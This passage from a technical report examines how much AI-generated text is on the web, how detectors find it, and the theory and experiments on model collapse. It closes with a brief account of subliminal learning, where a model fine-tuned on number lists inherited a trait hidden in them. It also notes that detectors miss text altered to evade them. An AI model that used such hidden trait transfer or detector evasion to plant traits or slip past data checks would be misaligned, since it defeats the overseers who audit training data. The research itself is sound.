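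Losing 0.7% of human documents would hardly matter to a developer who already discards most of a crawl, unless the losses were concentrated in a particular kind of writing. Deliberate evasion is a bigger weakness. ProseLens's detection rate fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points on AI text that had been altered to avoid detection. A developer would also have to keep retraining such a filter as new models appear. A large firm could probably afford this, and its decision to filter depends mainly on whether the synthetic text would harm its model.

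### Audits of released corpora

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl and FineWeb for pages from three web addresses that they knew served computer-generated documents. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from these addresses, and one page captured in early 2025 had reached the released version of FineWeb. A generated page can therefore pass every filter in a widely used pipeline. The study does not show how common such pages are, because the researchers looked only for documents they could already identify.

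Labelling the corpus itself comes closer to measuring how much synthetic text it contains. WildAI, a dataset that Russell and colleagues released in 2026, labels FineWeb documents by format, topic and authorship, using Pangram 3.3.2 for authorship. Rajendhran and colleagues drew a million documents from it to train their detectors. They took only English documents of at least 500 words in eight formats, and excluded any that Pangram had labelled as mixed. The proportions in that subset reflect what the researchers needed for training, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of FineWeb is synthetic.

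For documents as long as these, false positives should not distort an audit much. Rajendhran and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4 on 10,000 documents from C4, a web corpus that predates ChatGPT, and it flagged none. It is harder to tell what a positive label implies for training. Suppose the rabbit breeder writes a detailed outline of what she saw in her hutches last winter and has a chatbot turn it into an article. Pangram will probably label the article AI-generated, which is correct about the wording, but the observations are hers and may not appear anywhere else in a model's training data.

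Rajendhran and colleagues built a second detector, IdeaLens, to find out where a document's ideas came from. They trained it on document outlines reworded to remove most of the original phrasing. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of articles that a language model had written from only a topic. When the model had followed a full outline of a human-written document, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%. IdeaLens was less accurate in the reverse case, flagging 68% of 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from an AI's outline. Pangram flagged 8% of them.

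An audit that relies on wording will thus count some documents with fresh human content as synthetic, and miss some in which a person has written up a machine's ideas. It is unknown which error is more common on the web. The ideas that IdeaLens attributed to AI tended to use details that would fit any similar subject and to leave out costs and drawbacks, so a corpus could lose some of its detail even if people had typed every word.

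### Do newer crawls make worse models?

In 2024 the FineWeb team tested each of the 96 crawls by training two models of 1.8 billion parameters on it. Each model used a different random sample of 27 billion tokens from the crawl, after basic filtering and deduplication. The team averaged the benchmark scores of the last three saved versions of both models. The 192 models took more than 60,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

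Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and models trained on the latest crawls did well. The team looked for changes in the most common web addresses and for benchmark questions that had leaked into the crawls, but found no conclusive explanation. They then wondered whether synthetic text might be helping. To measure it roughly, they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT used a lot, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". These expressions appeared at a roughly constant rate up to a crawl in spring 2023 and then rose steeply, while the models' scores stayed strong.

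People also use these expressions, and plenty of ChatGPT's output contains none of them, so the count shows a trend but not the percentage of text that is synthetic. Hugging Face considered its test too simple to establish that synthetic text improved the newest crawl, and concluded only that it "does not seem to drastically harm it". Hugging Face also doubted whether the result would hold for much larger training runs.

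The crawls in the comparison also contained little synthetic text. The newest dates from April 2024, when about 7% of web pages with enough text to classify were synthetic, perhaps somewhat more in English, based on the growth rates from Visokay and colleagues. The share has since more than tripled. If 7% of synthetic text did a little damage, a comparison with only two models per crawl could easily have failed to detect it, particularly when crawls also differed for reasons that nobody could identify. Newer crawls might have had better pages in other respects, which would have hidden a modest loss.

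The benchmarks may also have been poorly suited to detecting model collapse. The team chose tests that give a clear signal for small models after limited training. Such tests mostly measure common knowledge and everyday reasoning, but the concern about collapse is that models lose rare content. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens learns little rare content from any crawl, so it has little of it to lose. This is one reason to take the team's doubt about larger runs seriously.

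Extending the comparison to a newer crawl would take little compute by the field's standards, roughly 600 chip-hours for two more models. It would test the effect of much more synthetic text, but would still mix that effect with everything else that had changed on the web. Splitting a single crawl by authorship label would be more informative. One model could train on a random sample and another on a sample that excludes documents flagged as AI-generated, with the two samples matched for topic and length. A difference in the models' scores would then be much easier to attribute to the synthetic text.

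### Frontier models have kept improving

The most capable models have continued to improve while the synthetic share of the web has more than doubled in roughly two years. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 recorded a new high of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

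Desai and colleagues observed similar progress on a somewhat related task. They asked 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 to judge who had written a document and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, got both right 59% of the time, and the best models of late 2026 were right about 91% of the time. Among the 61 models with a score on Epoch's index, accuracy and general capability had a correlation of 0.94.

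This record rules out the most extreme prediction, that a web with this much synthetic text would already have stopped progress. We can't tell from it how much harm, if any, the text has done, because so much else changed at once. Developers used far more computing power for training. They also relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. This method needs little new web text. In addition, they bought or commissioned private data and deliberately generated training text. The index would rise by 14 points a year if all these changes added 14 points and web contamination had no effect, but also if they added 17 and contamination subtracted three.

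It is also unknown how much synthetic web text these models were trained on. Desai and colleagues point out that outsiders have no access to the pretraining corpora of frontier models. The developers may have filtered out most of the synthetic text or relied on older crawls. If so, the models' progress would be evidence that firms can work around contamination, but little evidence of how training on synthetic text affects models.

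A broad index may also miss the loss that matters here, since a model could get better at mathematics and programming while forgetting obscure facts and unusual styles. Another experiment by Desai and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Given comments by active Reddit users, but no web access or list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 69% of the users. The comments were newer than its training data, so it must have learned how these people write, and whatever synthetic text it trained on had not erased the differences between their styles.

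However, all of those users had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. A model would be expected to lose the writing of people who have published little first, but the experiment cannot show whether earlier models, trained on a web with less AI-generated text, would have recognized them any better.

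## The mathematics of training on generated text

Suppose someone counts the words in a million-word corpus and builds a crude language model that draws words at random in the same proportions. They use it to generate a second million-word corpus, build a second model from that corpus in the same way, and repeat the process. A word that appeared once in the original corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from the second. If it is absent, the second model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it, because each model is built only from the previous model's output.

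Shumailov and colleagues showed that this process must end with a corpus that repeats a single word. Each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original text. The researchers call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

Rare words tend to disappear long before collapse is complete. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a word that appears *m* times in the original text survives *k* rounds of training with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−*m*/*k*). A word that appeared 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. For a word that appeared once, the chance is about 2%.

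Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the time until only one word remains is proportional to the size of the corpus times its entropy, a measure of variety. With a corpus the size of the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the rarest words start to disappear in the first round of training.

Error can come from a model's inability to represent the data, as well as from finite samples. A single bell curve fitted to the weights of dwarf and giant rabbits will peak at a weight that few rabbits have, no matter how many are weighed. Without other sources of error, this error doesn't grow after the first generation, because a second bell curve can copy the first one perfectly.

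The training procedure can add errors of its own, even with unlimited data, and these can recur in every round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies this in diffusion models, which many image generators use. It finds that one such error, called truncation, is enough to make successive models drift away from the real data, even when each round includes some fresh real samples.

### A worked example with the normal distribution

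We draw *n* samples from a normal distribution with variance σ² and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. We then draw *n* new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Its expected value is σ²(1 − 1/*n*), and since every round repeats the error, the expected variance after *k* rounds is

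σ²(1 − 1/*n*)^*k*

With 100 samples per round, 99% of the variance is left after one round and about 37% after 100.

A typical run ends with less variance than this average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. A few runs with unusually high variance keep the average up, while the median run has only about 13% of its original variance left after 100 rounds.

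Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays constant, but the median still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, and in every run the variance eventually shrinks to zero. Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem about normal distributions for this corrected version, so the collapse does not depend on a biased estimate.

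Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds needed to lose most of the variance grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, *n*. With a billion samples, 100 rounds would remove about a ten-millionth of the expected variance, so sampling error is negligible for anything common on the web. For a rare subject, the effective sample size is closer to the number of pages about it. If a dozen pages describe how to feed one unusual breed of rabbit, the size of the whole corpus does little to keep their content from being lost.

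### Replacement and accumulation

Both examples assume replacement, in which each generation's data takes the place of the earlier data. Under accumulation, new data joins a pool that still contains the original, so a word in the counting example can never disappear from it. The word's share drifts at first but settles as the pool grows and each new batch matters less. A word that appeared 100 times would typically end up within about 10% of its original share.

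*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two regimes in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The first model estimates the weights from real examples. It then labels the same inputs with its predictions plus fresh random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. The test error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the true weights.

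Under replacement, the error of the *k*th model is

σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × *k*

Under accumulation, it is

σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of examples added in each round. The fraction at the front is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data. The formulas assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

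Under replacement, every round adds as much error as the first. Under accumulation, the batch added in round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the pool, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first round.

The table shows each error as a multiple of the first model's error. It includes an intermediate case from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which developers discard the old data but generate more synthetic data each round. It also includes a comparison in which all the labels are real.

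| Training data | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, same amount each round | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output, amount growing each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all later output | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Same amount of data, all real | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Generating more data only slows the growth of the error, while keeping the original data stops it. However, when data accumulates, the 100th model has a hundred times as much data as the first, and its error is still 63% higher. With real labels, that much data would have cut the error to a hundredth of the first model's.

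### How a small synthetic share can limit progress

That wasted data is the subject of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied a single round of training, also with linear regression, and asked what happens as the training set grows while a fixed share of it stays synthetic. The real examples follow the true weights and the synthetic ones follow slightly wrong weights. When there are many more examples than features, the test error is approximately

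σ²*d*/*N* + *p*²*c*²

where *N* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² is the average squared gap between the predictions of the wrong weights and the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The error therefore stops falling at *p*²*c*², however large the training set becomes.

According to the abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. The formula gives a floor for any fixed share above zero, so neither number is a threshold, but the floor is very low when the share is small. If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, a 1% share sets the floor at 0.0001, which matters only once there are around 10,000 examples per feature. At 24%, the estimated synthetic share of the web in August 2026, the floor is 576 times as high and exceeds the first term once there are more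 than about 17 examples per feature.

Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but only a weight of zero removes it. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, found that changing the order of the examples can also remove it. They studied stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch, similar to how developers train language models. The floor remained when real and synthetic examples arrived in random order, but it disappeared when all the synthetic examples came first, because the later real ones gradually corrected the errors. Both weighting and ordering require the developer to know which examples are synthetic.

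Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In both studies, synthetic data could harm larger models more, because they fit its errors more closely as well as the real pattern. Dohmatob and colleagues found that this trend can reverse for models that are very large relative to their training data, though the synthetic data still does some harm.

### Why the results seem to disagree

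The results for accumulation and for a fixed synthetic share are compatible because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error stays bounded from one model to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues found that adding more data eventually stops improving a model. The accumulation row in the table is consistent with both findings.

The accumulation and fixed-share models also make different assumptions about where synthetic data comes from. In the accumulation model, the first synthetic labels come from a model trained on *n* real examples, so they become more accurate as *n* grows. In the fixed-share model, the source has a fixed error that more data does not reduce.

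Researchers also use the term "model collapse" in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern changes in the output: its variance vanishes, rare content disappears, distinct groups merge or go missing, or content appears that the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how much additional data improves a model.

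Two teams can disagree about the same graph because they define collapse differently. In one experiment, the error of a face-generating model doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only growth without limit, said the same result showed that accumulation avoids collapse.

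When a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its variance shrinks to zero with either the corrected or the maximum likelihood estimate, but its mean also changes randomly from round to round. With the corrected estimate, the expected squared distance from the true mean grows without limit. With maximum likelihood, the variance shrinks fast enough that this expected squared distance never exceeds σ², the original variance. Maximum likelihood therefore leads to collapse if the word means vanishing variance, but not if it means unlimited error.

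Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not rise catastrophically on the web but that some rare content will be lost, though they don't know how much or how fast. Two of the four also worked on the accumulation paper, so they have a stake in the debate. But they acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had compared replacement and accumulation under the definitions that don't concern average error. This gap is important because a proof that average error stays bounded does not guarantee that rare content survives.

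### How much real text is enough

The accumulation model is pessimistic in assuming that no real data arrives after the first round. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, kept that assumption but extended the result well beyond linear regression. They proved that models trained by maximum likelihood on all the data accumulated so far stay close to the true distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided each round's sample is large enough. The required sample size grows only slowly with the number of rounds.

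The proof also requires the model to meet certain conditions, such as that its probabilities change smoothly as its parameters change. Without such conditions, accumulation can fail quickly. Barzilai and Shamir constructed cases in which the first model is excellent but the second may already be far off, even though the original data is still in the pool. They built these cases to make a mathematical point, and they believe that neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately.

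People keep adding human-written pages to the web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, accounted for this. In their setup, each round adds a mixture of real samples and samples from the latest model to a pool that keeps all earlier data, and the developer cannot tell the two kinds apart. For normal distributions, they proved that the estimates converge on the truth as long as the real share of new data stays above some fixed level above zero, however low. The real share can even fall towards zero if it does so slowly enough.

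This avoids the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found because the synthetic source improves along with the model, but the improvement can be very slow. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it improves more slowly. In this setup, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data when most of it is real, but about 32 times as much when 90% of each batch is synthetic. Surveys that count new pages and articles as synthetic if they are mostly synthetic put the share at roughly a third to a half, just below the point where the slowdown begins.

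*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies replacement in a broad class of simple statistical models. It shows that adding a single outside data point in each round can be enough to prevent collapse, however many synthetic points accompany it. Collapse here means that the model gets stuck producing a few outcomes. The paper's equations imply that with *m* outside points per round, the model ends up about as accurate as one trained once on 2*m* real points. One point per round therefore prevents collapse but leaves the model very inaccurate, and adding more synthetic data does not help.

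### What selection adds or removes

In the analysis so far, every synthetic sample goes straight into the next training set. But people who use chatbots often ask for several drafts, choose one and edit it before publishing. Whether this helps depends on how they choose.

Choosing the most typical outputs can be far more damaging than sampling error. In the normal distribution example, if people discard the 5% of samples furthest from the mean before each new fit, the variance falls by about 24% every round, and only about 6% of the original variance is left after ten rounds. Larger samples do not prevent this. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites work showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

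Checking output against the world has the opposite effect. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies in which even minimal feedback about what is true greatly reduced the risk of collapse. If the pet-shop owner deletes a claim about feeding that she knows is wrong from years of keeping rabbits, the page contains information that did not come from the model. If she just picks the draft that reads most smoothly, she adds her taste, which may well be similar to everyone else's.

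### When many models share the web

Most of this theory describes a single line of models, each learning from its predecessors, whereas the web mixes text from many developers' models. In the formula for a fixed synthetic share, if ten models supply equal parts of the synthetic data and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the floor falls to a tenth of *p*²*c*². Errors the models share do not cancel. Many errors are probably shared, because developers reuse the same crawls and released datasets and sometimes train on one another's output.

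*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as a network in which some learn from others. Whether a model collapses depends on whether a chain of training connects it to an unstable source. A model trained only on synthetic data can therefore avoid collapse if its source is stable, while one trained partly on real data may still collapse because of another developer's unstable model. Experiments in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) support the idea that variety among models helps limit collapse.

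### Which assumptions fit the web

Accumulation describes the web much better than pure replacement does, because most old pages are still online, Common Crawl keeps its earlier collections, and large developers have their own copies. But developers train on a selection of the accumulated pages, and some selection rules favour recent ones. The Olmo 3 team, for example, keeps only the newest copy of each page, which is a small step towards replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that error seems to level off when each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data, but nobody had proved this at the time.

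Of these models, Turgeman and Tirer's best matches how data arrives on the web, where old pages persist, people add new ones, and synthetic text is unlabeled. Its synthetic samples are less realistic because they come from a model with no lasting flaws, whereas developers deliberately train chatbots after pretraining to write in a particular manner. More web text will not remove that manner, so this part of the difference between chatbot and human writing behaves like the fixed error *c*² in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula.

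If both descriptions are partly right, models trained on unfiltered web text should keep improving, but more slowly than they would on human text alone, and should retain some of the chatbots' habits. The size of these effects depends on *c*², which is an input to the theory, and on how people select and correct what they publish, which nobody has measured across the web. The number of generations matters less so far. Even if the web is four model generations past ChatGPT's release, the accumulation formula gives an error about 1.4 times the first model's. The theorems about endless retraining apply to a much more distant future.

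## Controlled experiments with language models

The results in the last section come from word counts, bell curves and linear regression. Other researchers have run the same loop with language models. They train a model, have it write text, train another model on that text and measure how much worse the new model is.

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Nature* in 2024. They took OPT-125m, a pretrained model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64. The researchers then trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. Their published examples run to the ninth generation.

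Each model's score was its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

Later models that saw no original data did worse, but it is hard to tell by how much. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean an increase of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28, though the second reading doesn't fit a starting value of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues read a graph in an earlier version of the paper as showing a rise, then a partial recovery to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. Some of the later models' output was nonsense. The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits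 with tails of different colours.

In a second run, each new generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This run is closer to the web, where old pages remain available. But its models also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference. It is also not safe to assume that 10% is enough in general. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), current evidence suggests that adding small, fixed proportions of real data does not stop collapse, and how much human text is enough is still an open question.

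### The effect of how models pick their words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding strategy, determines which one is used. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations and outputs the most probable one. This resembles discarding the samples furthest from the mean in the bell-curve example, so it should speed up collapse.

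Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much the strategy matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on WikiText-2. Each model then wrote 256 tokens after every 256 tokens of human text, and the next generation trained only on this output. The first GPT-2 model had a perplexity of about 29 and the first SmolLM2 model about 13. The table shows the perplexity nine generations later.

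| Decoding strategy | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the most probable token | 83 | 90 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Sample from the 50 most probable tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Sample from the tokens that make up the top 95% of probability | 49 | 22 |
| Sample with a slight preference for probable tokens | 45 | 24 |
| Sample from the model's own probabilities | 59 | 15 |

Training SmolLM2 on text generated with beam search made its perplexity almost seven times as high, while text from plain sampling raised it by about a tenth. Developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, so the *Nature* experiment, which used it, probably overstates how fast chatbot text would damage a model, even if that text replaced all the human-written training data.

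The strategy also changes the kind of damage. With a slight preference for probable tokens, both models became repetitive, and a score for varied phrasing fell from above 80 to about 25, compared with 89 for the human text. With plain sampling, GPT-2's text became more varied than human writing and much less coherent.

### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation by pretraining small models, with 9 million to 126 million parameters, from scratch, which avoids the head start of a pretrained model. The original data was TinyStories, a set of children's stories with 470 million tokens. In each generation, the latest model generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it.

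The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, began with a perplexity of 6.2, converted from the loss figures in the paper. Under replacement, this rose to 10.9 in the fourth generation and 18.4 in the tenth. Under accumulation, it fell to 5.7 in the fourth generation. The larger models followed the same pattern. Perplexity still rose under replacement when more synthetic data was used. A fourth-generation model trained on as much text as its counterpart in the accumulation run, all of it generated by its predecessor, had a perplexity of 8.8.

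Perplexity fell as synthetic stories accumulated because the models had not yet learned all they could from the original stories, and a larger pool gave them more training. They read their training data only once. Another comparison suggests that synthetic text was a poor substitute for further training on the originals. A model that read a fifth of the original stories once had a perplexity of 12.9. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered this to 9.8, but reading those original stories three times lowered it to 7.3.

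TinyStories is an unusual stand-in for human writing because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. The stories use a small child's vocabulary and contain few of the rare facts and unusual styles that people worry about losing. The TinyStories experiment supports the mathematical result that accumulation keeps average error bounded, but it is weak evidence about whether rare content survives.

### Mixing in synthetic text on purpose

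Other researchers have trained much larger models on mixtures of web text and synthetic text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text was Common Crawl without quality filtering. Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the synthetic text. It rewrote crawled pages as clear, encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, and it wrote new textbook chapters on topics from the crawl.

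The study measured how well each model predicted text from 14 English collections and from Wikipedia. The table compares each mixture with crawled text alone. The last column comes from a finer search with about 400 more models.

| Synthetic text | All synthetic | Two thirds synthetic | One third synthetic | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as clear prose | No better | Better | Better | About 30% |
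| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better | Better | Better | About 50% in small runs, about 30% in larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Much worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

In the larger runs, a model whose training data was one-third rewritten pages needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to match a model trained on crawled text alone. The 30% figure is approximate, since the finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. Pages rewritten by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were better training data than pages rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter version, but pages from a 70-billion-parameter version were no better than those from the 8-billion-parameter model.

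When Kang and colleagues extended their curves to unlimited data and model size, almost every mixture had a lower predicted error than crawled text alone. These results do not necessarily contradict the theorem that any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. The theorem assumes that the real examples follow exactly the same pattern as the test data, but in these experiments the real examples were raw web pages and the tests used mostly cleaner text. Rewriting a messy page can bring it closer to the test text, and that gain can outweigh the errors it adds. The projection is also uncertain because it extends from models with 3 billion parameters to models of unlimited size.

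Raw crawled text is a weak baseline for judging synthetic text, because developers discard most of it. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead compared synthetic text with pages that had already passed a strict quality filter. They had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, identify the purpose of each page and write an improved version, then mixed the best tenth of the rewrites with the best tenth of the original pages. Training on the mixture gave a higher average score on 22 tests than training on the filtered pages alone, by 1.0 percentage point for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points at 7 billion.

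In the smaller runs, however, rewrites alone did worse than filtered pages alone, by 1.9 points at 1 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 3 billion. At 3 billion, an equal mixture gained almost nothing, and the 1.3-point gain came from a mixture of 60% original text and 40% rewrites. Part of the benefit probably came from variety, since without rewrites the models trained on the same filtered pages four times. Still, at all three sizes, the best mixture did slightly better than twice as many filtered web pages.

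Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, applied rewriting on the largest scale of the three studies. Their dataset, part of Nvidia's Nemotron family, has 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text. They used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to clean up low-quality pages and turn high-quality ones into summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs. In one comparison, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The model trained on the dataset's highest-quality part, which was nearly half synthetic, scored 59.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while a model trained on an earlier filtered web dataset scored 53.4.

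Su and colleagues also changed the quality filters, so rewriting accounts for only part of the improvement. The format of the synthetic text may also have helped on this test, because some of the generated questions were multiple-choice. In a longer run of 15 trillion tokens, their model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only half a point on average across ten tests. Nearly all of that half point came from MMLU, and their model scored lower on six of the other nine tests.

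### Why planned mixtures differ from the web

These studies rule out the idea that synthetic text is harmful simply because a model wrote it. They are less informative about web contamination, because the developers knew which text was synthetic and controlled almost everything about it. The developers could set the proportion of synthetic text, adjust it if results were poor, and discard the worst nine tenths of the rewrites. Someone training on a web crawl gets whatever share of synthetic text passes the filters.

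Rewritten pages and generated textbook chapters also differ in their source material. A rewritten page starts from a page that somebody published, and Su and colleagues told their model to keep facts and numbers. The rabbit breeder who has a chatbot tidy up her notes on winter feeding produces something similar. The pet-shop owner who asks for 600 words on the same subject supplies only a topic, so the result is closer to the textbook chapters in Kang and colleagues' study. Those chapters helped when they made up a third of the data and hurt when they made up two thirds. The proportion of web pages that resemble each kind is unknown.

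In all three studies, the model that wrote the synthetic text was also larger than the models trained on it, so the smaller models could gain some of the larger model's knowledge. A new frontier model, by contrast, is usually more capable than the older models that wrote most of the synthetic text on the web.

The web's synthetic text also comes from many models, which could make it safer to train on than one model's output if the models make different mistakes. The multi-source runs in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) were designed to test this. But if chatbots make the same mistake, for example about how much cabbage a rabbit can safely eat, a hundred shop sites could repeat it in different words. Deduplication would keep every version, and a model trained on them would learn the error as if it came from independent sources. None of the mixing studies included errors that spread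 in this way.

### Using a detector to clean the training data

If contamination is a problem mainly because it is unlabelled, a detector might supply the missing labels. Drayson and colleagues tested this on pools in which a third to a half of the text was human. They did not tell the training procedure which texts were which. A detector gave each text a probability *q* of being machine-written, and the procedure drew texts at random with weights proportional to

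(1 − *q*)^*b*

where *b* is at least 1. With *b* equal to 1, a text with a *q* of 0.9 is drawn a ninth as often as one with a *q* of 0.1. A larger *b* penalises suspect texts more. Unlike a strict filter, this method does not exclude a human text completely because the detector is unsure about it.

Models trained on the whole pool got worse over nine generations, while those trained on the weighted samples did not. Final perplexity was 1.5% to 7.4% lower with weighting in eleven of twelve settings, and 26% lower in the twelfth. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, weighting did better than a perfect detector that removed every synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. A simpler possible explanation is that the models given weighted samples trained for longer, since the weighted sample was one and a half times the size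 of the pool and therefore three times the size of the human-only set.

Detection was easier in this experiment than it would be on the web. The detector was 95% accurate on the types of text it had trained on, but 86% on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4. The text it had to detect came from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are far weaker than GPT-4, and without weighting, that text became easier to detect as it degraded. On the web, a detector encounters new models that write better than the ones it was trained on, and He and Govindan's classifier missed the output of several such models.

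A rough calculation shows how much a detector's accuracy matters. Suppose 25% of a corpus is synthetic and a developer discards everything that a detector flags. With a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, the rates used earlier for Open Pangram, 8.9% of the remaining text is synthetic. With ProseLens's benchmark rates of 98.9% and 0.7%, less than 0.4% is. In the theory of a fixed synthetic share, the lowest achievable error depends on the square of that share. The weaker detector would therefore cut this error to about an eighth of its unfiltered level, and the stronger one to less than a thousandth.

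That calculation treats the missed texts as typical synthetic texts. If the detector misses mainly the output of one popular new model, the missed texts will resemble one another and do more harm than the same percentage of typical synthetic texts. The detector could also remove unusual human writing by wrongly rejecting it. Drayson and colleagues might not have noticed such a loss, because they measured average performance and the general variety of the output.

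### Diversity and style

A language model's output can become less varied while its test scores hold up. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2024), Guo and colleagues trained language models on synthetic text over several generations. The models' output became less diverse in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, according to the summary in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026).

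Accumulation does not fully prevent this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on pictures of faces, keeping all the earlier data. The later models still generated faces of both sexes but apparently no longer produced details such as glasses, although they could reproduce glasses when given a picture that contained them. A language model might similarly interpret an unusual phrase correctly but rarely write one.

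Even careful rewriting loses some detail. Su and colleagues found that their model oversimplified long passages, so they had it rewrite pages in shorter pieces. They also had to remove stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". People who paste chatbot text onto their sites may take neither step. Kang and colleagues found that their synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than crawled text. The words their models handled worst, including some Danish and Turkish ones, were often common in the tests but rare or absent in the training data. On average, the benefits of cleaner text outweighed this problem, but that average is weak evidence of how well the models work for Danish readers.

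### Hidden traits and the shared base model

Generated text may also pass on traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

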